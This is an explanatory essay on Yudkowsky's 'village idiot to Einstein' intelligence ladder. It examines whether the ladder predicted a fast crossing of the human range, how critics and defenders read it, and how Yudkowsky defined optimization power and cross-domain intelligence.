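# Whether AI has reached the general capability behind the "village idiot to Einstein" prediction

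## The intelligence ladder and the dispute about it

The intelligence ladder is a diagram by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He drew it in his lectures and printed it in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. It shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Albert Einstein, in that order, near the left end of a horizontal line with no units. The two humans are almost side by side, and the line continues, empty, to the right of Einstein. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the scale he thought most people imagine, in which the village idiot is at the bottom and Einstein is at the top. "Village idiot" is a loose old insult, used here for the least able human adult.

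Yudkowsky put the two humans close together because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. He attributed Einstein's advantage to a few "engine tweaks" and considered the step from a chimpanzee's brain to any human's far larger. He left the space on the right for minds well beyond any person's, such as the planet-sized computers of science fiction. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disputed the drawing early on, telling Yudkowsky at the 2006 Singularity Summit that Einstein should be much farther to the right.

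Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the ladder in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and again in a TED talk a year later. In the excerpt published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, AI needs many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, then passes the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". Told this way, the ladder is a forecast that an AI will pass the highest human rung soon after reaching the lowest. This may be called the time claim.

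Many readers understood Yudkowsky's diagram the same way. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander gives the example of a forecaster who might predict mouse-level AI in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, the average person's level in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. If the ladder is right, the forecaster is wrong to space these evenly, and for all anyone knows AI could reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

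### Why a short human stretch was alarming

The time claim drew on an older idea, which Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace to the mathematician I. J. Good in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements to make, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. Clever humans design machines, so by his reasoning the explosion would start somewhere near the human marks on the ladder. If those marks are close together, an AI too dull to do research may need very little more engineering to do it better than anyone alive.

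Takeoff is the usual name for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length, and *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary that an online reading group discussed in 2014, gives his bands: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. It also gives his model, which is a single equation:

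rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose recalcitrance stays constant. If a fixed team of human engineers supplies all the effort, intelligence grows linearly. If the system itself supplies the effort in proportion to its intelligence, each gain speeds up the next and growth becomes exponential. Bostrom calls the point where most of the effort comes from the system itself "crossover". He thought recalcitrance would probably fall around human level and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

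Crossover is a demanding condition, as an example in *Superintelligence 6* shows. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% quicker to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback is negligible, and it becomes noticeable only when the product speeds up nearly everything the staff do. The summary disagrees with Bostrom's argument. It identifies the most controversial step as the assumption that, once people put a lot of effort into a human-level system, either growth is already explosive or crossover is close.

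So an AI might cross the human range quickly either because the range is short or because the AI has begun to drive its own improvement. The closeness of the village idiot and Einstein on the ladder bears only on the first reason. Bostrom relied on both when he wrote of a "few moments."

The speed of the crossing mattered for safety because a slow one would give people years to live with AIs of roughly human ability, study their faults and correct them. If the crossing took days, people might have no chance to correct any AI after the first one able to do serious harm. Alexander called the prospect disorienting, and dangerous if the AI was poorly aligned, meaning that its aims did not match those of its builders.

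He had believed the time claim and had used Go to support it. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old playing under a heavy handicap. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional without a handicap, and in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. His confidence was shaken by longer histories from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress. By her figures, chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. The dispute over the ladder therefore began before the AI systems that are now its main subject existed.

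### Language models, reward and agents

Chess and Go programs each do only one thing, so a critic of Grace's histories could object that such programs don't belong on a ladder of general intelligence. Language models weakened that objection, because a single model will attempt almost any task a person can describe.

Petrova (2026) describes a large language model as an algorithm that learns from immense amounts of internet text and calculates which word should come next. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that what the human author wrote next would have received a slightly higher probability, and it repeats this step over a vast body of writing. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook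 is easier for a system that has learned some chemistry, so the model acquires a good deal of knowledge and skill as it learns to predict text. The resulting model writes roughly the way people write, since people wrote everything it learned from.

Developers then train the model further with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and a program or a human judge scores the attempt. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. Nobody has to write an example answer for it to copy. This matters to the argument about the ladder because imitation relies on what people have already written, and geniuses wrote little of it. Reinforcement learning can take a system past the best human examples, as it did in Go, but only on tasks where the outcome can be scored reliably.

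An AI agent is a language model connected to software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a way to run code. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it. An agent has to plan the work, notice errors and decide when to stop, whereas a model that only answers questions leaves these things to its user. Whether AI can do a person's job unaided is therefore mostly a question about agents.

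### The critics' argument

Critics of the ladder look at several years of language models that seem better than some people and worse than others. Put in numbered form, their argument is this:

1. The ladder is a prediction that an AI which reaches the lowest human rung will soon pass the highest.
2. AI has reached the lowest human rung in the capability that the ladder ranks.
3. Years later, AI has not passed the highest human rung.

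The prediction failed. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, but his concession does not settle what the original diagram meant or where today's systems belong on it.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "soon" means less time than the years in premise 3. Most of the dispute is over the word "soon" and the phrase "the capability that the ladder ranks".

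Some people deny premise 3 outright, though it looks like the plain factual one. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026), a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith cites open mathematical problems that AI had recently solved and concludes that machines smarter than people are already here. He grants that humans are still better at some mental tasks, but he is struck by how little has changed. People still commute, and employment and productivity have moved only modestly. If he is right, AI has crossed the human range within a few years, roughly as the ladder's readers expected, but the explosion that was supposed to follow has not happened.

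Those who accept that AI has not passed Einstein have four other ways to resist.

They can deny premise 1 and say that the ladder never included a timetable. Adam Scholl, a contributor to LessWrong, the web forum where much of this dispute has taken place, reads Yudkowsky's essay this way. He takes its point to be that the differences in intelligence we are used to, between people or between people and animals, tell us little about how large such differences could be in principle. On this reading, an AI could spend ten years between the village idiot and Einstein without contradicting the essay. Bostrom's talk needs a separate answer because it explicitly mentions time.

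Or they can deny premise 2. On this not-reached defence, the time claim is untested because no AI yet has the general capability it refers to, meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across many fields, as opposed to a large collection of separately learned skills. Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong contributor, argues that pretraining on human text very quickly brings a system to something resembling human performance, and that progress then slows because text by ordinary people is easy to collect and text by brilliant people is not. If the model's internal procedures differ in kind from human thinking, this slowdown is weak evidence of how fast a truly general AI would go from dull to brilliant. He still expects events to follow the ladder once such an AI exists. The defence needs some independent sign that such an AI has arrived, since otherwise no amount of progress could count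 against it.

A third group accepts premise 3 but does not see it as a problem. In a comment on *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post, one reader expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better than humans at almost everything in less than five years, and thought this quick enough for the graph to have served its purpose. Some defenders would allow a decade. A few years is short compared with the many decades AI research took to get anywhere near human level, but whether it is short enough depends on which forecast is being defended. A takeoff of months or years falls within Bostrom's moderate band, but in Alexander's example the crossing happened overnight. Anyone who argues this way also gives up the not-reached defence, because a crossing can't be timed until it has begun.

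The last option is to reject the idea that intelligence falls on a single line. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that one AI system can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, sometimes within a single field. They understand general intelligence as the ability to reach a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. Turning that into one number requires choosing the goals and environments and weighting each one, and a different, equally reasonable choice would put the same system somewhere else. On this view, whether AI has reached the lowest human rung or passed the highest has no definite answer until someone picks the weights, and no choice of weights is the correct one.

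Ordinary experience with the models lends the objection some support. Petrova reports research in which language models did remarkably well on the verbal parts of traditional IQ tests but struggled with the visual and numerical puzzles. The LessWrong post against intelligence graphs opens with a model that could write Python and speak dozens of languages but produced 401 words when its user asked for exactly 269. One commenter replied that a different model, OpenAI's o3, got it right. But if no single line can hold both humans and machines, the objection undermines Yudkowsky's diagram as well as the critics' premises 2 and 3.

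## Distance, time and room above: three claims in the original texts

The critics' first premise is that the ladder stands for the time claim, that AI will pass quickly from the lowest human rung to the highest. Whether that is fair depends on the text, because writers have also used the ladder to make two other claims. The design-distance claim is that all human brains have nearly the same design compared with the brains of other animals or with possible machines. The headroom claim is that far more intelligence is possible than any human has. A person can hold any one of the three without the others. Human brains might all share nearly the same design even if engineers needed a century to find the next improvement, and intelligence far above Einstein's might be possible even if AI approached it slowly.

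### The arrow in the 2006 chapter

Yudkowsky (2006) made all three claims in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, almost two years before he published the diagram. He wrote it as a chapter for a volume on global catastrophic risks edited by Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic. The draft is dated 31 August 2006, but Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, so later writers may cite the chapter as Yudkowsky (2008).

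His argument for the design-distance claim comes from genetics. If an organ works only when an animal has ten particular genes, and half the population carries each gene, the chance that one animal has all ten is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. Natural selection can barely favour an organ that works so rarely, so complicated machinery has to become universal in a sexually reproducing species. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. People likewise share the machinery of the brain and differ in its details. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that, on the range from amoeba to human, everything between the village idiot and Einstein "fits into a small dot".

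The genetics is a good reason to think that people share the same mental organs, but it doesn't show how much minor variations in those organs affect what a person can do.

The time claim comes later in the chapter, where Yudkowsky gives several reasons an AI's intelligence might rise sharply. The ladder is the last of them. He writes that the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point among all possible minds, but people treat them as the two ends of the scale, so anything duller than a dull human simply looks dumb. He pictures the level of AI as an arrow creeping up the scale. As long as AIs can't speak fluently or write scientific papers, people keep calling them dumb. Then the arrow crosses the small gap from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month.

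He immediately added that he didn't expect exactly this, because he didn't think self-improvement would follow a straight line. So the month is not his forecast, and a critic who presents it as one is being unfair. But the disclaimer doesn't help a defender much either, because he was doubting the steady pace. He was describing how an AI that improves at a constant speed could still surprise everyone, because people had put the marks in the wrong places.

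Language models were writing fluent prose when hardly anyone thought they could do research on their own. The story instead groups fluent language with writing scientific papers, as things AIs can't yet do just before they rapidly surpass everyone.

Yudkowsky expected a sharp rise mainly for the reason Good gave, that a smarter AI is also better at making itself smarter. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reaction dies away if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off, is below 1, and grows by itself if *k* is above 1. The physicists added uranium and graphite layer by layer until *k* reached 1.0006. The neutron count then doubled every two minutes, because a generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second and 1.0006 multiplied by itself over 1,200 generations is roughly 2. Without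 the small share of neutrons that arrive late, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the same way, an AI's self-improvement will die away if each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, but will grow by itself at 1.0006, even if its engineers have made no sudden change.

The reactor argument works whether or not the village idiot and Einstein are close together. It also doesn't specify the level of ability at which an AI would go critical. If that happens below the village idiot, the AI may cross the human range in days. If it happens only once the AI is better at AI research than the best people, human engineers have to push it across the whole human range, which may take many years. A slow crossing would therefore be strong evidence against the first possibility but almost none against the second.

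Another of his reasons is that natural selection acted on our ancestors fairly steadily and their brains grew without any sudden leap, yet they went from living in caves to building skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. He also argued that a promising prototype might attract $100 million, which could buy a thousand times the computing power. He doubted that this would produce a thousand times the intelligence, but he thought a modest increase in hardware might make a large difference, because a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with a prefrontal cortex about six times as large.

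Yudkowsky used physics to argue that there is room above human intelligence. Nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second at most, and each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires. A brain that ran a million times faster would break no physical law, and it would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He asked how likely it was that AI would cover the whole distance from the amoeba to the village idiot and then stop exactly at human genius. This is a good argument against expecting AI to stop there, but AI could pass that point without stopping and still take decades to do so.

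He had no exact theory to calculate with, but he thought a sharp rise was the most likely outcome. He planned for one partly because that was the cautious thing to do. He wrote that if slow growth had been the cautious assumption, he would have demanded plans that survive an AI staying near human level for years or longer, and that he was unwilling to give a narrow range on this subject. So he did make a forecast in 2006 that today's critics can hold against him, though he gave it as a probability and allowed for slow growth.

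### A diagram without a clock

The famous drawing appeared in May 2008 in *My Childhood Role Model*, where Yudkowsky called the distance from village idiot to Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs", which limits the claim to that space. He added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two apart and that our descendants may not see much difference either. He doesn't say in the essay how long an AI would take to get from one mark to another, so Scholl, who denies that the ladder ever had a timetable, is right about this text.

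The setting makes the claim about distance harder to separate from the claim about time. The essay first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, where it opened with the graph Yudkowsky drew when he lectured "on the Singularity". In the later book edition, the lectures are on the intelligence explosion. His audiences had come to hear about machines that rapidly improve themselves, and it would have been natural for them to take the closeness of the two marks as part of the reason for the speed.

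Much of the rest of *My Childhood Role Model* is about how much room there is above human intelligence. Yudkowsky wrote that evolution fitted people to chase deer and then argue for a larger share of the meat, so for Einstein, doing physics with such a brain was like building the fastest car ever made out of Jello. Multiplying two three-digit numbers mentally is hard, even though trillions of synapses fire. If an important insight takes five minutes, a mind awake sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, and no human gets anywhere near that. These are reasons to think that a better-designed mind could do far more than Einstein did, but they are not evidence about when one will be built.

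Readers criticized the diagram in the blog's comments. One pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by Yudkowsky's test the distance from a mouse to Einstein is tiny too. This is a problem for the argument as he put it, because a list of shared organs can't show both that people are close together and that chimpanzees are far away. The design-distance claim needs a finer measure, and evolutionary time is the obvious candidate. A later commenter noted that our lineage split from the chimpanzees' six or seven million years ago, whereas our ancestors of 500,000 years ago were already much like us in anatomy. That fits Yudkowsky's spacing, but it measures how long natural selection took, and natural selection works by keeping lucky accidents.

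Anna Salamon, who also wrote with Yudkowsky about the risks of AI, made the comment that matters most for the critics' first premise. She said the graph might look very different depending on whether it showed the design effort needed to build an intelligence or what that intelligence can accomplish. She found it obvious that the gap in design effort between chimpanzees and humans is immensely larger than the gap between one human and another. She found this less obvious for accomplishment, especially if one counts differences rather than ratios. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Einstein accomplishes 100 units, the village idiot 1, and the chimpanzee 0.001. The step from chimpanzee to village idiot is then larger than the step from village idiot to Einstein as a ratio (1,000-fold against 100-fold), but far smaller as a difference (about 1 unit against 99).

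Yudkowsky called this a fair point and agreed that accomplishment was the less obvious case, but he doubted that the two graphs would differ as much as the commenters thought. He replied that anyone can produce a steep slope by choosing a biased scale, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity, and asked whether a scale natural to a chimpanzee or to a vastly superior mind would favour Einstein so heavily. He wanted to rank the thing in the head that produces accomplishments. If one of two identical Einsteins were in an asylum and the other did physics, historians would judge them very differently, although they would be equally intelligent.

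He also imagined a virus that killed enough clever people to lower the whole distribution of IQ by one standard deviation. He thought the next generation would still have physicists, and that some of them would be people who manage a McDonald's in our world. They would have seemed bright from childhood, and their schools would have treated them as bright. He may well be right, but one standard deviation is a small part of the distance from the least able adult to Einstein.

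Other readers objected to the lower end of the scale. In *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*, a later LessWrong discussion of the essay, one argued that people with the most severe intellectual disabilities can probably do less than an average chimpanzee, so the human and ape ranges overlap. Someone on the original thread mentioned a baboon that had worked competently as a railway signalman in the nineteenth century, and would not have trusted the village idiot with the job. This matters because the time claim starts from the lowest human level. If that level means the least able human being, a machine might pass it without anybody noticing, and the time from there to Einstein will look long. If it means a slow-witted villager who can talk and tend sheep, the period starts much later.

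### When the texts do mention time

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with Robin Hanson, an economist who was sceptical of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book. Yudkowsky said that AI development would probably at some point involve a fast, local increase in capability, where "fast" meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He said this would produce an AI far smarter than anything else around, which could quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades.

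This is bolder about timing than anything in the chapter or the essay, and critics are entitled to quote it. But the weeks or hours begin "at some point", which he didn't tie to the village idiot or any other mark on the ladder. If an AI took ten years to get from village idiot to Einstein, then went critical and pulled far ahead within two weeks, the 2008 forecast would have come true even though the time claim had failed.

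Bostrom did make the time claim plainly, putting a "few moments" between the village idiot and Ed Witten. That is bolder than his own analysis, which allowed for a takeoff lasting months or years. And since a takeoff starts from roughly human ability, the time an AI spends at the bottom of the human range may come before the takeoff begins.

In a 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander changed Yudkowsky's argument in two ways. He widened the design-distance claim, which had compared brain designs, by saying that the gap between an average person and Einstein was trivial in any objective terms, including number of neurons and performance on various tasks. Salamon had warned nine years earlier that performance might give a different answer. Alexander also softened the time claim, saying only that the overnight crossing could happen "for all we know".

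AI Impacts gives the strongest form of the argument in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. All humans are basically identical in design, so the band of human-level intelligence must be very narrow, and AI will therefore probably cross it "in a blink", without spending years being employable but limited. AI Impacts agrees that human brains are very similar but rejects the reasoning.

Premise 1 is therefore accurate about Bostrom's ladder passage and roughly accurate about what Yudkowsky thought likely between 2006 and 2008, though he had reasons besides the ladder. It is inaccurate about the essay where he printed the diagram. His 2025 concession is separate evidence about what he had believed.

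### From a short distance to a short time

Even if no author had ever mentioned time, a critic could still argue that the design-distance claim commits its holders to a quick crossing. The reasoning treats the ladder as a road, on which

time between two marks = distance between them ÷ speed of progress

Suppose AI takes ten years to get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot and continues at the same speed. If that distance is 120 times the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, AI crosses the human range in a month, as the arrow does in the 2006 chapter. If it is only four times as long, AI takes two and a half years. The diagram's line has no units, so it doesn't show which ratio is right, and "tiny" could describe the human range in either case.

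The formula also works only if the distance and the speed refer to the same kind of change, and this is the weakest part of the inference. The design distance between two human brains is roughly the amount of change that would turn one into the other. Engineers improve AI through different changes, to systems with no hippocampus or prefrontal cortex, and a system that matches the village idiot's abilities may have a very different design from his. The short distance to Einstein for a human brain is therefore poor evidence of how long the distance is for an AI.

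Grace, whom Alexander quotes on Slate Star Codex, gave a reason to distrust the inference even for brains. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and selection removes them only gradually, so some people carry more than others. Abilities will therefore vary noticeably however hard it is to improve on the best brain. Breaking a random piece of a machine will often make it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. Einstein may differ from the village idiot mainly in having fewer harmful mutations. An engineer could learn from this that brains are easily damaged, but very little about how to turn a poor AI into a brilliant one.

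Alexander usually likes explanations of this kind, but he thought this one did not solve the main puzzle. The difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein, yet computers had taken decades to go from mediocre human to genius level in field after field.

He suggested that people may do tasks their brains didn't evolve for, such as chess, by a kind of emulation. Imagine a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. Strong chess players may be the ones who can use more of the brain's underlying power. People with nearly identical brains would then differ enormously in skill, and a machine would take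 a long time to get from the weakest players to the strongest. He thought driving didn't fit this theory, because brains evolved to recognise objects and move around them, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best. He also considered that machines might be far above people in some parts of a task and far below in others, but he couldn't see why the average should fall inside the human range so often.

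The explanation he thought fitted the data best drops the ladder's spacing altogether. On a hypothetical "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far ahead of the chimpanzee, as people intuitively expect. But a project that reaches the chimpanzee in five years gains four points a year, so at that steady speed it reaches the village idiot after twelve and a half years and Einstein after fifty, spending three times as long inside the human range as it took to get there.

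Alexander invented those scores and found only weak evidence for them. The encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). This is Salamon's problem again. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500, so the spread among the men was not much smaller than the gap between the smallest-brained man and the largest-brained chimpanzee. Brain volume is a crude measure of intelligence, as Alexander said. Still, anyone certain that the human range is short should be able to name a measure that shows it, and brain volume doesn't clearly do so.

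In a 2008 comment objecting to the original essay, bob unwin9 used the psychologists' division between System I, which is fast, automatic thinking, and System II, which is conscious reasoning. Einstein and the village idiot share most of System I. Both learned the grammar of their native language as children without lessons, both can guess what other people want, and both know how solid objects behave. In System II they may be very far apart. The commenter's impression was that somebody good at conscious reasoning does more of it well in half an hour than a person of average IQ does in a lifetime. Part of the reason is practice, and part is that the best reasoners have learned methods that their culture took a long time to develop.

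Another reader answered that this was Yudkowsky's point: if people differ so little biologically, the huge differences in what they achieve must have other causes. The reply, which seems right, is that anyone predicting what a machine will be able to do has no reason to leave out learned skill. If Feynman or von Neumann really is far from the village idiot in deliberate reasoning, the distance matters whether genes or training produced it. But a machine would not necessarily cross that distance slowly. A language model learns from text, and people have written down many of their methods of reasoning, so the learned part of the gap might be the easier part for it to acquire.

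The inference about speed requires progress to be steady or accelerating as AI enters the human range, and readers of Overcoming Bias were already arguing about this in 2008. One suggested that thinking might become exponentially harder as the thinker grows, so that every fixed increase in a brain's size slows it by orders of magnitude. That would rule out superintelligence, and with it the claim that there is room above human intelligence, as firmly as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion. The same commenter doubted that the problem was so severe, because human brains seem to range from under 1,000 cubic centimetres to perhaps 2,000 without the larger ones becoming drastically slower. Another expected a real AI to be "only slightly better than humans if not worse for a long time", because intelligence takes slow, piecemeal work and has no simple solution.

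If the human range is as wide as Alexander suggested, steady progress would take a long time to cross it in areas like common sense, scientific planning and political acumen, as it did in chess. But evolution produced that whole range quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. A wide range would therefore weaken the time claim but strengthen the headroom claim. He admitted that easy scaling did not match the AI of 2017, when every better chess engine or self-driving car took a great deal of work, and he left open whether it would match later systems once they had reached some critical mass.

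## The capability the ladder's authors had in mind

The line in Yudkowsky's diagram has no label, so anyone placing an AI on it has to work out what he was ranking. He had written about this in 2006, and he wrote much more in the five months after he published the diagram. Large language models did not exist yet, so he can't have shaped his definitions to include or exclude them.

Yudkowsky offered the ladder in *My Childhood Role Model* as the scale for discussing AI and "theoretical optima of rationality", a wider subject than IQ. Yudkowsky (2006) had already distinguished general intelligence from *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. It describes how people differ from one another. By general intelligence, Yudkowsky meant the capacity, shared by all people, to handle a wide range of mental tasks that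 other species can't comprehend. He compared *g* to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

By this definition, the village idiot has general intelligence. He may do badly on every test, but he can follow a conversation and learn a new chore by watching someone do it. An AI might therefore score well on an IQ test and still lack general intelligence.

Yudkowsky also meant more than book learning. He counted social skill, musical talent and enthusiasm as products of the brain, and he complained that the word "superintelligence" makes people picture a machine that is good at chess or abstract mathematics. He wanted them to also think of persuasion, predicting and manipulating people, and long-term strategy. By that standard, solving mathematical problems is weak evidence that an AI has reached Einstein's level in everything the ladder ranks.

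### Small targets in large spaces

Yudkowsky's basic notion was the optimization process, a system that hits small targets in large search spaces and so has coherent effects on the real world. A search space is the set of all possible outcomes. Almost none of the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla would make a working vehicle, but the engineers found one that does. Yudkowsky gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can predict where they will end up without being able to predict a single turn, because the friend is steering towards the airport. Natural selection also counts as an optimization process, although it has no mind.

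Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, showed how one might measure this. List every possible outcome and rank them by the system's own preferences. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. These chances are often absurdly small, so he turned the fraction upside down and took its logarithm to base 2, which gives an answer in bits:

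optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a machine has 1,024 possible settings, each equally likely to come up by chance. A system that finds the best one has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, and because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, it has exerted 10 bits. If it finds only the 64th best, 64 settings are at least that good, so the target is 1 in 16 and it has exerted 4 bits. Finding the worst setting takes 0 bits, since every setting is at least that good. Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

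The measure depends on knowing the system's preferences. Some mind might have wanted exactly the order in which a coin lands over thirty flips, even if that order looks random. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, from October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed using part of the evidence to infer the system's preferences and power, then testing whether the two together predict what it does next. He admitted that nobody will be able to calculate the number for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate. So nobody can settle the dispute over the ladder by calculating how many bits of optimization power a current AI exerts.

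In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people give little credit for a solution that comes to them without effort, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. He thought this was one reason so many people said AI had made no progress, since programs that missed even the obvious answers seemed "dumber than a village idiot". He added that the algorithms of the time did entirely lack some real abilities.

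A rough test for the lowest human rung is whether a system can do what nearly everyone finds obvious. An AI that solves rare problems but fails at obvious ones does badly on this test. But Yudkowsky was partly describing a bias in how people judge, so one silly mistake doesn't prove that a system belongs below the village idiot.

### Dividing by the cost

In a comment on that essay, Hanson asked how optimization power differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered the next day on Overcoming Bias with *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, whose title was his proposed definition of "intelligence". To measure intelligence, he divided optimization power by the resources the system used. Alternatively, one could ask how much earlier design work it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources.

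Yudkowsky had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest rating an AI by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that managers count lines of code as "lines produced" when they should count them as "lines spent". Memory and processing power are also resources that a system uses. Slate Star Codex lists the number of neurons as one objective measure of how far a mouse is below a chimpanzee, but by Yudkowsky's reasoning this compares the resources the two animals use.

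The division changes the result a great deal. Suppose two programs are looking for one winning ticket among 1,048,576, a 20-bit target. The first checks tickets one at a time and needs about half a million checks on average. The second asks yes-or-no questions that each rule out half the remaining tickets, so it needs only 20. Both exert 20 bits, but the first uses about 26,000 checks per bit and the second uses one question per bit. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that a measure that ignores the number of attempts will usually rank exhaustive search as the best method.

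Natural selection is powerful but inefficient. It produced the bee and the beaver, and it operates across almost as many fields as people do, but it works by running millions of real experiments on living things. Yudkowsky concluded that evolution is "unbelievably stupid" by human standards. He quoted the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who said a graduate student can do some things in an hour that evolution could not do in a billion years. The student can rule out whole classes of possibilities without trying them.

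Hanson thought simply dividing by resources made little sense. He preferred an economist's production function, which gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs and features, and so shows how much output rises when a single feature changes. He said the hard part is deciding which features count as "intelligence". Yudkowsky replied that economists can let markets value inputs and outputs, but an AI has to value them itself, as a hedge fund does. An intelligent AI may also reach its goal by skipping the intermediate steps that an economist was measuring.

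That is a fair reply about the difficulty of measuring output, but it doesn't justify dividing by resources. A later commenter imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader and a phone that uses a thousandth of the resources and thinks like a second-grader. Division puts the phone far ahead, though in ordinary English the supercomputer is smarter. Yudkowsky himself wrote that anyone interested in raw impact could speak of optimization power directly. The fear behind the ladder was about impact, so an AI that does what Einstein could do should probably count as having reached Einstein's level, however many resources it uses.

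### Working across fields

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows why Yudkowsky put "cross-domain" in his definition. It examined hundreds of millions of moves a second and could steer a game against Kasparov into the small set of positions in which it had won. It exerted many bits in chess but scored zero on every other problem, because it could do nothing except play chess. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. That is far easier to plan than a winning game against Deep Blue, but the machine had no way to foresee it or respond.

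Yudkowsky made the same point with a tiger. It will follow a man who runs and wait beneath the tree he climbs, but it has no defence against poisoned meat, because its evolution did not prepare it for that. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can watch them both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength.

He also did not think that people are general in every sense. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no intelligence could do well in all possible universes, most of which are featureless noise. People are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. They do well with fairly simple processes in an orderly universe, and within those limits they can learn whole new fields by observation. He expected an intelligence to cope, in reasonable time and with reasonable resources, with something it has never seen or a slight change to the rules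 of the game.

The formula gives a number of bits for one problem, but it has no rule for combining ability in chess with ability in dam-building, or for deciding how many fields are enough. One reader complained that the cross-domain part appeared nowhere in the mathematics, and another that people can draw the boundaries between fields however they like. The weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised in 2026 was already present in the 2008 definition. The argument that AI has not reached this capability depends on generality, which is the one part of the definition that Yudkowsky described only through examples.

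*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) uses many of the same examples, so it is the best evidence that the ladder's two main promoters had the same capability in mind. They wrote that nearly all AI professionals agreed that existing systems fell short of people in some critical way, and that a consensus was emerging that the missing trait was generality. Programs that equalled or beat people did so only in a single restricted field, with competence their makers had deliberately programmed. Deep Blue "cannot even play checkers, let alone drive a car or make a scientific discovery". They called it debatable whether human intelligence is truly general, but were sure that it applies far more widely than any other animal's.

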